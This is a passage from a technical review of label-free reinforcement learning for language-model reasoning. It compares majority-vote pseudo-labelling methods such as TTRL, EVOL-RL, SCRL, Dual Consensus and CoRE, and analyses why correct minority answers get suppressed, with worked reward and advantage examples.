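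Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" labels were correct. After removing these, they trained the same model on 12,769 problems whose labels all came from the model's own wrong answers. The trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, and no better than with a reward for format alone. It beat the starting model on single attempts but scored up to 6.1 points lower on pass@k for larger k.

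Zhu and Kang's result seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues' findings, but the two studies used different kinds of labels. Zhu and Kang trained for three passes on fixed labels that were all wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the labels changed with the model, and about a third of the majority votes were right. Zhu and Kang's result supports a modest interpretation of He and colleagues' gains, in which wrong labels can improve single answers by teaching format but make rarer correct solutions harder to find.

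Memorised test problems may also explain part of the Qwen result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that random rewards and wrong majority labels improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH-500 but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark without memorised problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

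Memorisation can't explain every gain from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused data. Both learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never ended above 9.5%. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, so the best run was partly luck. But the gap between the checkpoints must come from what each could already do.

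*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the clipping explanation, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Wilson and colleagues' measurements can't settle it because they describe the gradient at sampling time, before clipping has any effect. At that point, the majority vote agrees closely with gold labels, while a random reward shows no consistent agreement with them. This is good evidence that votes carry real information, but it is less clear how much of a trained Qwen model's improvement depends on that information.

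### Why gold labels still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues found that training on votes and training on gold labels led to different results, which would be surprising if the two gave nearly the same update at every step. After 20 steps, maj@64 on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with gold labels. Voting produced about 90% of the gold run's gain in single-attempt accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in maj@64. It mostly helped the model give its preferred answer more often and did less to change that answer.

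Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't clearly narrow the gap at step 10, so the gap probably isn't caused by too little averaging within each batch. Errors that persist from one step to the next may be part of the cause. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the errors grew with the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly but measurably faster than the 0.540 expected if they had no common direction.

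Wilson and colleagues' evidence is strong for individual updates but much weaker for long runs. A cosine of 0.030 is small, but by Proposition 1 the shared part would dominate after about 33 steps if the cosine stayed the same, and their main runs lasted 26. They trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used Llama only in the gradient comparisons. Those comparisons used raw gradients, which the Adam optimiser rescales before changing the weights.

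### When errors stop cancelling

Ye and colleagues' model collapsed into answering "1" to almost everything, an example of an error shared across problems. The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one of those for which Wilson and colleagues found that the initial vote update matched the gold update. Agreement at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that later votes will be safe.

At first, the wrong majority answer might be 12 on one problem and 7 on another, and the two errors have little in common. As "1" becomes the majority answer on more problems, more of the errors push the model in the same direction, and adding problems to the batch then also strengthens the shared error.

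Suppose that 65% of majority votes are wrong, gold alignment is 0.02, errors and gold gradients have equal length, and shrinkage is zero. By Proposition 2, in a very large batch, an error alignment of 0.0002 turns the update by about 4 degrees, an alignment of 0.02 turns it by 33 degrees, and an alignment of 0.2 turns it by 64 degrees.

Other models have converged on different answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that answered "0" to unrelated science questions after 846 steps of majority-vote training, even though the correct results appeared in its reasoning. When Hwang and Hwang trained a small model on 64 ten-option questions, it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports outputs of nearly random text that ended in the same final answer whatever the question, so answer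 entropy had collapsed while token entropy was very high.

Errors accumulate when training repeats a small set of problems instead of using fresh ones at each step. If a problem keeps the same wrong majority answer, its error points in much the same direction on every pass, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. A small batch also gives each problem more influence over the model's output on that problem. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a problem's own contribution is about 18% as large as the whole update in a batch of 16, compared with 4% in a batch of 128. The single-problem account becomes more accurate as the training set shrinks.

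Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fits this pattern. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on that set in *From the Inside Out* (2026), the majority's vote share rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with gold labels, but accuracy didn't improve to match. In Wilson and colleagues' runs on fresh problems, agreement with the majority rose almost as fast with gold labels as with majority-vote labels.

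He and colleagues found that training stayed stable on small sets but collapsed on larger ones. This is harder to reconcile with the batch-level argument, because the larger sets offered more variety. Perhaps a model soon becomes unanimous on a small set, so the errors on those problems stop growing, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which a shared preference can still win votes. Batch size may also matter, since those runs used 32 problems per update and Wilson and colleagues used 128. Repeating the runs on larger sets with at least 128 problems per update would show whether bigger batches prevent the collapse or only delay it.

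## Do rewards for novelty and entropy keep alternatives alive?

Rewards for novelty and entropy can preserve alternative lines of reasoning, but they do much less to preserve alternative answers. The methods in this section reward variety but keep the majority answer as the label, so a rollout whose answer loses the vote usually still becomes less likely. The best-known of them, EVOL-RL, had much higher pass@16 than TTRL in its developers' tests, although another group's test found no benefit.

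### How EVOL-RL scores a group

EVOL-RL adds three things to TTRL: a reward for unusual reasoning, a bonus for token entropy, and a looser upper limit on clipping. Zhou and colleagues take the vote as usual, then use a separate model to turn the reasoning in each rollout into a vector, or embedding. The cosine between two vectors measures how similar two solutions are. The novelty of rollout i is

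$$u_i = 1-\big(\alpha\,\bar s_i+(1-\alpha)\,m_i\big)$$

$\bar s_i$ is the rollout's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its highest similarity to any other rollout in the whole group. A high average indicates reasoning that follows the common pattern, and a high maximum indicates a near-copy. The default for α is 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues then rescale novelty separately within the majority and the minority, so that the least novel rollout on each side gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. With $\tilde u_i$ as the rescaled value, the reward is

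$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{majority answer}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{minority answer}\\ -1 & \text{no readable answer}\end{cases}$$

Majority answers therefore score between 0.5 and 1, and minority answers between −1 and −0.5.

Suppose five of eight rollouts give the wrong answer 12, one gives the correct answer 15, and two make slips that lead to 9 and 20. Four of the majority rollouts and the two with slips use a common method and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The fifth majority rollout uses a rare method and has a similarity of 0.5 to those six. The correct rollout has a similarity of 0.4 to all the others.

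| Rollouts | Novelty | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with answer 12, common method | 0.15 | 0.5 | +0.60 | +0.77 |
| One with answer 12, rare method | 0.50 | 1 | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| One with the correct answer, 15 | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.29 |
| Two slips, common method | 0.23 | −1 | −1.46 | −1.29 |

The rare route to the majority answer is reinforced about twice as strongly as the common one. The correct answer's penalty shrinks by 40%, but the update still makes that answer less likely. A wrong answer with equally unusual reasoning would get the same reduction.

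### What the reward protects

No minority answer can outscore a majority answer, however novel its reasoning. A minority answer can still get a positive advantage if the majority is very small, because the advantage depends on the group's average reward. If novelty averages 0.5 on both sides, the mean reward is 1.5v − 0.75, where v is the majority's vote share. When v is under one sixth, this mean falls below −0.5, the highest reward a minority answer can get, so the most novel minority rollout gets a small positive advantage.

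The novelty reward does not help a minority rollout when it is the only one. That rollout is both the most and the least novel in its group, and the published formula rescales its novelty to 0. Its reward is then −1, the same as for a rollout with no readable answer.

The reward has its largest effect in unanimous groups, which produce no policy gradient in TTRL. If all eight rollouts give the same answer, seven by a common method and one by a rare one, the rare one gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. This opposes the tendency of common methods to crowd out rare ones through sampling. But rescaling gives the same advantages however much the rare solution differs from the others, so it can also amplify trivial differences.

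Zhou and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simpler objective:

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r(y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d(y,y')]$$

Here r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, d(y, y′) is the dissimilarity of two independently sampled solutions, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest value of d. For each unit of probability moved from an incorrect solution to a correct one, expected reward rises by 1 and the variety term falls by at most $2\lambda D_{\max}$. The best policy therefore gives only correct solutions if λ is below $1/(2D_{\max})$. Under the theorem's assumptions about how solutions cluster, it also uses every correct method.

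The theorem assumes that correctness is known. If a majority vote supplies r(y) instead and the label stays fixed, the same proof shows that the best policy uses every method that reaches the majority answer and gives all other answers zero probability, including a correct minority answer. TTRL would have the same effect at its optimum.

### Results and ablations

In the six pairs of runs on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 in pass@16. EVOL-RL's pass@16 was higher than the starting model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was the 8B model trained on AIME 2024, whose pass@16 on those problems fell from 39.4 to 38.1. TTRL's pass@16 was usually lower than the starting model's.

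Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives pass@1 / pass@16 in percent for the 4B model.

| Version | Trained on MATH-500: AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH-500: AIME 2025 | Trained on AIME 2024: AIME 2024 | Trained on AIME 2024: AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| TTRL | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
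| Full EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| Without novelty reward | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 | 17.7 / 35.6 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
| Without entropy bonus | 18.3 / 38.5 | 14.7 / 34.3 | 10.0 / 31.4 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
| Without looser clipping | 12.2 / 31.8 | 11.4 / 31.3 | 14.1 / 26.7 | 8.1 / 31.1 |
| Novelty reward only | 12.8 / 38.8 | 12.5 / 37.4 | 16.6 / 26.9 | 9.2 / 32.2 |

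An earlier version of the paper argued that generic methods of preserving entropy are insufficient. The runs trained on MATH-500 support this: removing the novelty reward lowers pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0, about the same as TTRL's score, so the entropy bonus and looser clipping made little or no difference by themselves. In the runs trained on AIME 2024, however, those two methods alone raised pass@16 from 16.7 to 35.6, more than three-quarters of the full method's gain. The latest version drops the claim and says that the importance of each part depends on how much variety the training problems already provide.

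The novelty reward is the more consistent of the two. Used alone, it raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 10 or 11 points over TTRL in both settings.

Some of the other differences look like noise. After training on MATH-500, removing both the entropy bonus and the looser clipping did less harm than removing only the looser clipping. The AIME 2024 run without the entropy bonus ended with almost exactly the starting model's scores on all five benchmarks, as if it had hardly trained. The tables don't show the spread between random seeds, and one problem on an AIME set is worth 3.3 points.

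Zhou and colleagues also added the three parts to GRPO with gold labels, which raised pass@16 over standard GRPO by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025. Much of what EVOL-RL corrects is therefore a general tendency of this kind of training, which would be expected if common methods displace rare ones even when the label is correct.

### Recovery after an early collapse

Token entropy and response length fall early with EVOL-RL, as they do with TTRL. Unlike TTRL, EVOL-RL later recovers at what Zhou and colleagues call the "evolving point", after which entropy, length and accuracy on unseen problems rise together. The novelty reward may help explain the recovery, since it still produces updates when all the rollouts agree.

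They also measured how often a problem with a wrong majority answer still had at least one correct rollout. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. By step 180, it was 34.4% with TTRL and 50.9% with EVOL-RL.

EVOL-RL therefore kept the share near its starting value of 50.1% over the whole run. TTRL's run began at 46.6% with the same untrained model, so sampling noise alone can produce a gap of several points. The difference at the end is probably too large to be noise. The reward still penalises most minority answers, so they probably survive more because of the entropy bonus and learning from other problems. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that a wrong majority will be overturned.

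To test whether reasoning also became more varied, they had a large language model compare pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. It judged 11.1% of pairs to use different approaches before training and 22.2% afterwards. Other studies of voting lack this kind of direct evidence, but the test covered only 25 pairs before training and 51 after, and it didn't include a TTRL model.

### Another group's test

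In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested EVOL-RL as a baseline and got very different results. Averaged over nine benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, EVOL-RL's pass@1 was 0.7 to 1.4 points below TTRL's on all four models. They also report very low answer entropy, a sharp drop in response length and a clear fall in pass@32, which they interpret as collapse.

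The choice of benchmarks might explain part of this. EVOL-RL as published accepts an answer only if it contains a digit, so it must be changed to train on questions answered with a letter. But it also scored below TTRL in nine of the 12 mathematics comparisons and above it in only two.

Zhou and colleagues also saw shorter responses and lower coverage before the evolving point, so these runs may have ended before any recovery or never reached one. Researchers also often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Even so, the result suggests that EVOL-RL's recovery depends on the training settings.

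### What an entropy bonus can do

EVOL-RL's entropy bonus adds the average token entropy, multiplied by 0.003, to the quantity that training maximises. The average weights every position equally, so a choice between two methods adds as much as a choice between "so" and "thus" if the probabilities are the same. An entropy bonus can therefore increase variety in wording without adding new approaches.

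It also works better as prevention than as a cure. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the bonus pushes the difference between their scores towards zero with a force proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

When a model chooses between two options, the gradient of entropy with respect to the difference between their logits has magnitude 0.22 when the likelier option has probability 0.8, but only 0.007 when it has probability 0.999. Once training has almost eliminated an option, an entropy bonus therefore does little to bring it back. A larger coefficient would strengthen the effect, but it would also make the model less certain about choices that ought to stay certain, such as the digits in a calculation.

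### Asymmetric clipping

EVOL-RL sets the upper clipping limit ε at 0.28 instead of the common 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% before clipping takes effect, rather than 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% can't reach either limit, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains unlikely tokens, and raising it helps rare reasoning whose answer wins the vote.

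Raising the clipping limit, as EVOL-RL does, is consistent with *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), although the title may suggest otherwise. The paper uses "clip-high" to mean clipping a positive update. Raising the limit makes such clipping rarer and so raises entropy.

Their proof relies on language models usually giving almost all the probability to one next token. In a 3-billion-parameter model, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. When one token dominates, clipping positive updates lowers entropy and clipping negative updates raises it. When they isolated the two effects in an actual training step, the fall was two to three times as large as the rise, so equal clipping limits lower entropy overall.

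Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with gold rewards, three times for each setting. With equal limits of 0.2, average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.5%. Removing the upper limit raised it to 58.5%, and removing the lower limit reduced it to 50.2%. Average accuracy was about the same with and without the upper limit (38.0% and 38.2%). But removing the upper limit increased the standard deviation between runs on MATH-500 from about 1 point to 11. A moderate increase like EVOL-RL's may therefore be safer.

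Entropy fell under gold rewards even without the upper limit, so clipping is only part of the cause. Raising the limit also doesn't directly help a correct answer that loses the vote, because its tokens have negative advantages and the lower limit is the one that restrains how far each round of updates lowers their probabilities.

### Branching where the model is uncertain

Another approach changes how the model generates rollouts. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) first generates 12 complete solutions. It then finds the two positions in each solution where the model was most uncertain and generates two new continuations from each position, for a total of 60 rollouts. Because the continuations reuse the text before the branch, this takes about 60% of the tokens that 60 separate solutions would need.

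Branching gives the majority vote more variety for a given number of tokens, but the individual votes are less independent, because a mistake made before the first branching point appears in all five rollouts from that solution.

Liu and colleagues also propose two changes to the advantages, mainly to stop the model from becoming overconfident early in training. One limits advantages to between −2 and +2. With majority-vote rewards, this weakens the reinforcement of the winning answer only when its vote share is below 20%, and reduces the penalty on other answers only when that share is above 80%. In a group of 32 with one dissenting answer, that answer's advantage changes from −5.57 to −2.

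The other change multiplies each advantage by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which is larger for rollouts with below-average token entropy. Among solutions with a positive advantage, this favours the most confident ones, which is the opposite of rewarding variety. It also reduces the penalty on uncertain solutions when their advantage is negative.

| Model | TTRL | Branching | Rescaled advantages | Limited advantages |
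|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 49.6 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 40.9 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |

These figures are average pass@1 on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. The gains are modest, and all three changes lowered the Llama model's score on MATH-500. For two of the models, the TTRL scores are identical to those in the original TTRL paper, so the comparison may not come from matched runs. Liu and colleagues don't report pass@k, so it's unclear whether their method preserves solutions the model rarely finds.

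*ECHO* (2026) extends the idea by stopping branches in which confidence stays low or entropy keeps rising, but it still takes its label from the majority vote. In Zhou and colleagues' matched comparison on MATH-500, the model trained with ECHO reached a pass@16 of 86.4 on those problems and 30.6 on AIME 2024. The untrained model reached 89.6 and 32.4, and EVOL-RL reached 93.8 and 43.2. Branching at uncertain points therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a loss of coverage.

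Hao and colleagues' own method, ESRL, makes many copies of the model, adds a small random change to each copy's weights to create variety, and has each copy write one solution. The majority answer across the copies becomes the label for training the central model. Average pass@1 was 2.2 to 5.3 points higher than TTRL's on the four models, the strongest single-attempt result among these methods. But because the copies all start from the same model, they will often make the same mistakes, and the reward still penalises any copy that finds a correct minority answer.

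### Does similarity measure reasoning?

EVOL-RL works only if the embeddings reflect differences in reasoning and not just in wording. Zhou and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to compare pairs of solutions from the most and least similar thirds for each problem. It classified 90.6% of the dissimilar pairs as using different approaches and 77.2% of the similar pairs as using the same one. Solutions with low similarity are therefore seldom just rewordings, but nearly a quarter of the similar pairs used different approaches. Pairs in the middle third, which the test left out, are probably harder to classify.

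In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 reworded 300 solutions without changing their steps. Reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.83 to their originals, compared with 0.68 between separate solutions to the same problem. Zhou and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as marginal. But an identical copy would have a similarity of 1, so rewording produced about half as much apparent novelty as writing a separate solution. Rescaling stretches small differences within a group of near-copies, so a model could earn a higher reward there by changing only the wording.

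The choice of embedding model seems less important. Replacing the Qwen model with one from OpenAI lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 39.7, which is still far above the 27.0 without a novelty reward.

### Costs and tuning

Calculating novelty took around 100 seconds per training step, a small part of the total. The longer responses probably add more time. At step 105 of training on MATH-500, responses averaged 1,983 tokens with EVOL-RL, about four times the 488 with TTRL.

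The weight between average and maximum similarity hardly matters. Between 0.25 and 0.75, pass@16 changed by less than 1.5 points. The strength of the novelty reward matters a great deal. The default adds up to 0.5 for novelty, and Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2:

| Maximum reward for novelty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 / 88.7 | 12.1 / 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 79.8 / 93.8 | 19.0 / 43.2 |
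| 1 | 77.4 / 93.5 | 17.1 / 35.7 |
| 1.5 | 59.6 / 89.0 | 5.8 / 24.0 |
| 2 | 36.4 / 84.4 | 4.4 / 16.4 |

The figures are again pass@1 / pass@16. At a setting of 1.5, the most novel minority answer scores the same as the least novel majority answer, and pass@1 on MATH-500 is already below the untrained model's 67.4. In the example with eight rollouts, the unusual minority answer would get a positive advantage even if it were wrong. Without labels, a developer could not directly measure accuracy to see that the setting was too high.

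Liu and colleagues report similar difficulties with ETTRL. Training collapses if the sampling temperature is too high, and the best limits on the advantages seem to vary by model and dataset. Saving tokens also produced a smaller speed-up than expected, because GPUs handle many separate rollouts more efficiently than branching ones.

### When several answers are correct

Varied reasoning doesn't guarantee varied answers, and this is clearest on problems with several correct answers. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary TTRL and TTRL-CoCoV, a variant that encourages different lines of reasoning but keeps the majority label, and measured the share of valid answers each trained model found. On a task that involves reconstructing three-dimensional structures, Qwen3-8B found 9.1% of them after TTRL and 9.5% after the variant. A method with gold labels and extra weight for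 rare correct answers reached 54.5%.

Both label-free models came close to perfect accuracy in several versions of this task because they repeatedly gave one valid answer. On other tasks, the variant sometimes found slightly more answers than TTRL and sometimes fewer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rare answer can be either a valid alternative or a mistake, so simply giving more weight to rare answers would also reinforce errors.

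## Can a better label protect correct minority answers?

A better label can protect a correct minority answer, but usually only if that answer already has several votes or the model gives it with unusual confidence. Methods that use only the model's own outputs seldom protect a correct answer that appears once or twice. Outside checks, such as running code or proving the answer, add evidence that doesn't depend on how often an answer appears. But these checks are sometimes wrong, and JURY-RL, which requires a proof, checks only the majority answer.

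In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, nine share a wrong answer, four are correct, and three make one-off mistakes. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of −1.13 with TTRL and +1.73 with a gold label.

### Declining to reward a weak majority

Yan and colleagues propose SCRL, a version of TTRL that can leave a question without a positive label. An answer gets a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. An answer gets a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and its rollouts have at least average token entropy. All other answers stay unlabelled.

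A rollout with the positive label receives its answer's vote share as a reward. One with a negative label receives its answer's vote share minus 0.125, and an unlabelled one receives 0. Another term, with a weight of 0.1, favours answers with low token entropy.

The rule helps when votes are scattered. Suppose 10 of 32 rollouts give the same wrong answer, 8 are correct, and the other 14 all differ. TTRL would give each correct rollout an advantage of −0.67. SCRL labels neither of the two leading answers. If the other 14 answers all count as negatives, each correct rollout and each rollout with the leading wrong answer gets +0.88 (leaving out the entropy term).

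In the test case, however, the wrong answer has 56% of the votes and leads by 31 points, so SCRL rewards it. The advantage of each correct rollout barely changes, from −1.13 to −1.04.

A correct answer with under 12.5% of the votes can avoid a negative label only if its entropy is low. Correct rollouts from Qwen2.5-3B had an average entropy of 0.208 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.288 for incorrect ones, but on MATH-500 the averages were closer, at 0.245 and 0.272. Yan and colleagues report that negative labels on AMC were almost always accurate, but this doesn't show that correct rare answers are protected, because rare answers are usually wrong. If only one of 200 rare answers is correct, labelling them all as negative is 99.5% accurate even though it penalises the correct one.

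SCRL also still trains on problems that receive no pseudo-labels. The only reward on these problems is the entropy term, which favors confidence, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales that term to full strength whatever its weight.

Using 32 votes per problem, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on AIME 2025 from 1.9% to 8.4%, while TTRL raised it to 2.6%. Training on AIME 2025 also lowered the model's pass@16 on AMC from 67.5% to 60.2% with SCRL and to 54.2% with TTRL. The drop with SCRL was just over half as large as the drop with TTRL.

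Negative labels may matter more than abstaining. The AIME 2025 score dropped to 1.2% without negative labels, while labelling every majority answer as positive gave 3.9%. On Minerva, the same model did worse with SCRL than with TTRL (29.5% against 31.6%). Yan and colleagues explain that correct physics answers can differ in rounding or form, which splits the vote and leaves no answer above the threshold.

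### A second vote

Another way to test a majority answer is to disturb the model and see whether the answer remains popular. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 ordinary rollouts, then takes one gradient step on a temporary copy of the model to lower the probability of the tokens the model was most confident about in those rollouts. The copy generates 16 more rollouts, and the label is the answer whose vote shares in the two sets have the highest harmonic mean.

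Suppose the correct answer in the test case gets four votes both times. If the wrong answer falls from nine votes to three, the harmonic mean of its two counts is 4.5, and it still wins. If it falls to two, the mean is 3.3, and the correct answer wins.

Rollouts that match the new label get a reward of 1, those that match the ordinary majority get 0.5, and the rest get 0. If the second vote succeeds and only the ordinary rollouts enter the update, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.42. Rollouts with the former majority answer are almost unaffected, with an advantage of −0.09.

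Scoring answers by the harmonic mean of their votes in the two samples can make a correct answer the label when it has a quarter of the ordinary sample's votes, but hardly ever when it has only one. With one vote there, it scores below 2 however many votes it gets in the second sample, so it can't beat an answer with at least two votes in each. An answer missing from the ordinary sample scores zero.

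Du, Cao and colleagues prove that the second vote selects the correct answer, assuming that the gradient step nearly eliminates the wrong answer and largely spares the correct one. But the step suppresses confident tokens without any information about correctness, so it also suppresses those that lead to a correct majority. Du, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when both samples share the same bias.

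The measured benefit is small. Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.9% with Dual Consensus, 50.2% with TTRL and 53.5% with gold labels. On five benchmarks, replacing the second vote with the ordinary majority lowered the average from 56.3% to 56.0%.

Removing the half reward but keeping the second vote lowered the average further, to 55.4%. The version that scored 56.0% effectively lacked both features, because the half reward never applies when the label is the ordinary majority. The second vote therefore doesn't seem to help without the half reward, though differences this small may be noise. Roughly tripling the size of the gradient step had a larger effect, cutting the average to 50.5%.

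### Rewarding every answer by its share

A reward can also depend on the whole distribution of answers, so that a minority answer earns something. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, combine each answer's number of votes $n_a$ among M rollouts with the average token entropy $u_a$ of the rollouts that reached it:

$$r_a=\hat p_a+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{n_a}{M}\Big)(1-u_a),\qquad \hat p_a\propto\frac{n_a}{u_a}$$

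The first term is a vote share adjusted for confidence. The second is an exploration bonus for rare but high-confidence answers, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength.

A positive reward isn't enough to make an answer more likely, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. If all answers have equal entropy, the average of the first term is the sum of the squared vote shares, so an answer becomes more likely only if its share exceeds that sum. In the test case, the sum is 0.39 and the correct answer's share is 0.25. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of −0.69, which is better than TTRL's −1.13 but still negative.

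The exploration bonus changes nothing here because the answers have equal entropy. It narrows the gaps between rewards by a constant factor, and GRPO's normalisation widens them again. The bonus matters only when entropies differ. With the averages Yan and colleagues measured on AIME 2024, the correct rollouts would get −0.36 without the bonus and +0.10 with α = 0.5. A confident wrong minority would benefit in the same way.

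To reduce noise, the method also discards answers whose adjusted share is below a threshold, including the correct answers that most need protection.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.8% with this method and 15.8% with TTRL, but Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with this method (47.8%) than with TTRL (48.7%). The smaller model's TTRL scores on three benchmarks are identical to those in the original TTRL paper, so they may not come from matched runs. Du, Huang and Li don't report pass@k, so it's unclear whether more correct minority answers survive.

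### When can a minority overturn the vote?

CoRE gives the clearest account of when a smaller group of rollouts can outweigh a larger one. Mehrish and Vascon connect rollouts that give the same answer, and strengthen the connection when their text is similar and the model was confident in both. The method starts with equal weight on every rollout, then repeatedly shifts weight towards groups whose members are strongly connected.

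Since each rollout starts with the same weight, a larger group has a head start. Let the wrong answer have m rollouts with an average connection strength of $c_w$, and the correct answer $n^*$ rollouts with an average strength of $c^*$. Without confidence weights, the correct answer wins only if

$$c^*>\frac{m-1}{n^*-1}\,c_w$$

For 8 correct rollouts to win against 24 wrong ones, their connections must be 3.3 times as strong as the wrong group's. A lone correct rollout has no connections, so it can't beat a connected group.

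Text similarity can't provide a factor of 3.3. Mehrish and Vascon compare rollouts by how often short character sequences appear in them, and this measure is never negative. With their settings, connection strength therefore ranges from 0.55 to 1. The largest possible ratio is 1.82, below the 2.67 that the correct answer would need in the test case.

The required ratio is lower when the model is more confident in the correct answer. If the correct rollouts have an average log-probability per token that is δ higher, the ratio is multiplied by $e^{-\delta/0.25}$. A gap of 0.31 lowers it from 3.3 to about 0.95, so the smaller group can win even with slightly weaker connections. If the model is more confident in the wrong answer, the required ratio rises.

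Mehrish and Vascon examined 128 MATH problems with 64 rollouts each. CoRE corrected 10 wrong majority labels and replaced 4 correct ones with wrong answers. In one correction, CoRE chose a correct answer with 2 votes over the leading response, an empty answer box with 5 votes. A simple program could have excluded those 5 rollouts from the vote. Most of the other corrections also involved empty or repetitive outputs.

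There was only one problem, in geometry, where CoRE succeeded and the plain vote, confidence-weighted voting and the graph without confidence all failed. The correct answer had 8 votes and a fluent wrong answer had 14. By the formula, the correct answer needed a ratio of 1.86 to win, slightly more than text similarity can supply. The small confidence gap of 0.05 lowered the required ratio to 1.52.

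Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised pass@1 by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. A correct minority answer still gets no reward if it doesn't win. CoRE also gives higher rewards to rollouts that resemble the rest of the winning group, which is the opposite of a novelty reward. It may therefore speed up the loss of rare reasoning paths even when it chooses the right answer.

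### Leaving the answer tokens out of the update

Ye and colleagues' method, Outcome-Masked GRPO, calculates advantages from final answers but doesn't apply them to the tokens inside the answer box. This prevents training from directly raising the probability of writing "1" there, which was how their majority-vote model came to give that answer to almost every question.

The mask doesn't protect correct minority answers, because the reasoning tokens still receive the rollout's advantage. The basic reward is the answer's vote share plus one point if the answer is readable. In the test case, each correct rollout again gets an advantage of −0.69, now applied only to its reasoning tokens.

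A second component can help minority answers more. The model receives two of its solutions to a problem at a time and writes only a short final answer, which also counts towards the vote shares. With eight rollouts and both orders of each pair, this adds 56 answers.

Suppose the model always recognises a correct solution. If three of the eight rollouts are correct, their answer gets 39 of the 64 votes. If only two are correct and five share a wrong answer, the correct answer gets 28 votes, and the wrong one can still win with up to 35. The comparisons give a sizeable correct minority a larger share of the votes, provided the model judges solutions better than it writes them.

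On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 67.3% with Outcome-Masked GRPO and 59.6% with majority voting. The gain across nine benchmarks was 2.6 points on that model but only 0.3 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When the models trained on the test questions, the average gain was 4.2 points. These scores mainly show that training became more stable, which can happen even if no correct minority answer wins a vote.

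### Checking votes with code

Liao and colleagues run code to check rollouts, which adds outside evidence to the vote. Rollouts that pass get more weight, and the winning answer still becomes the label.

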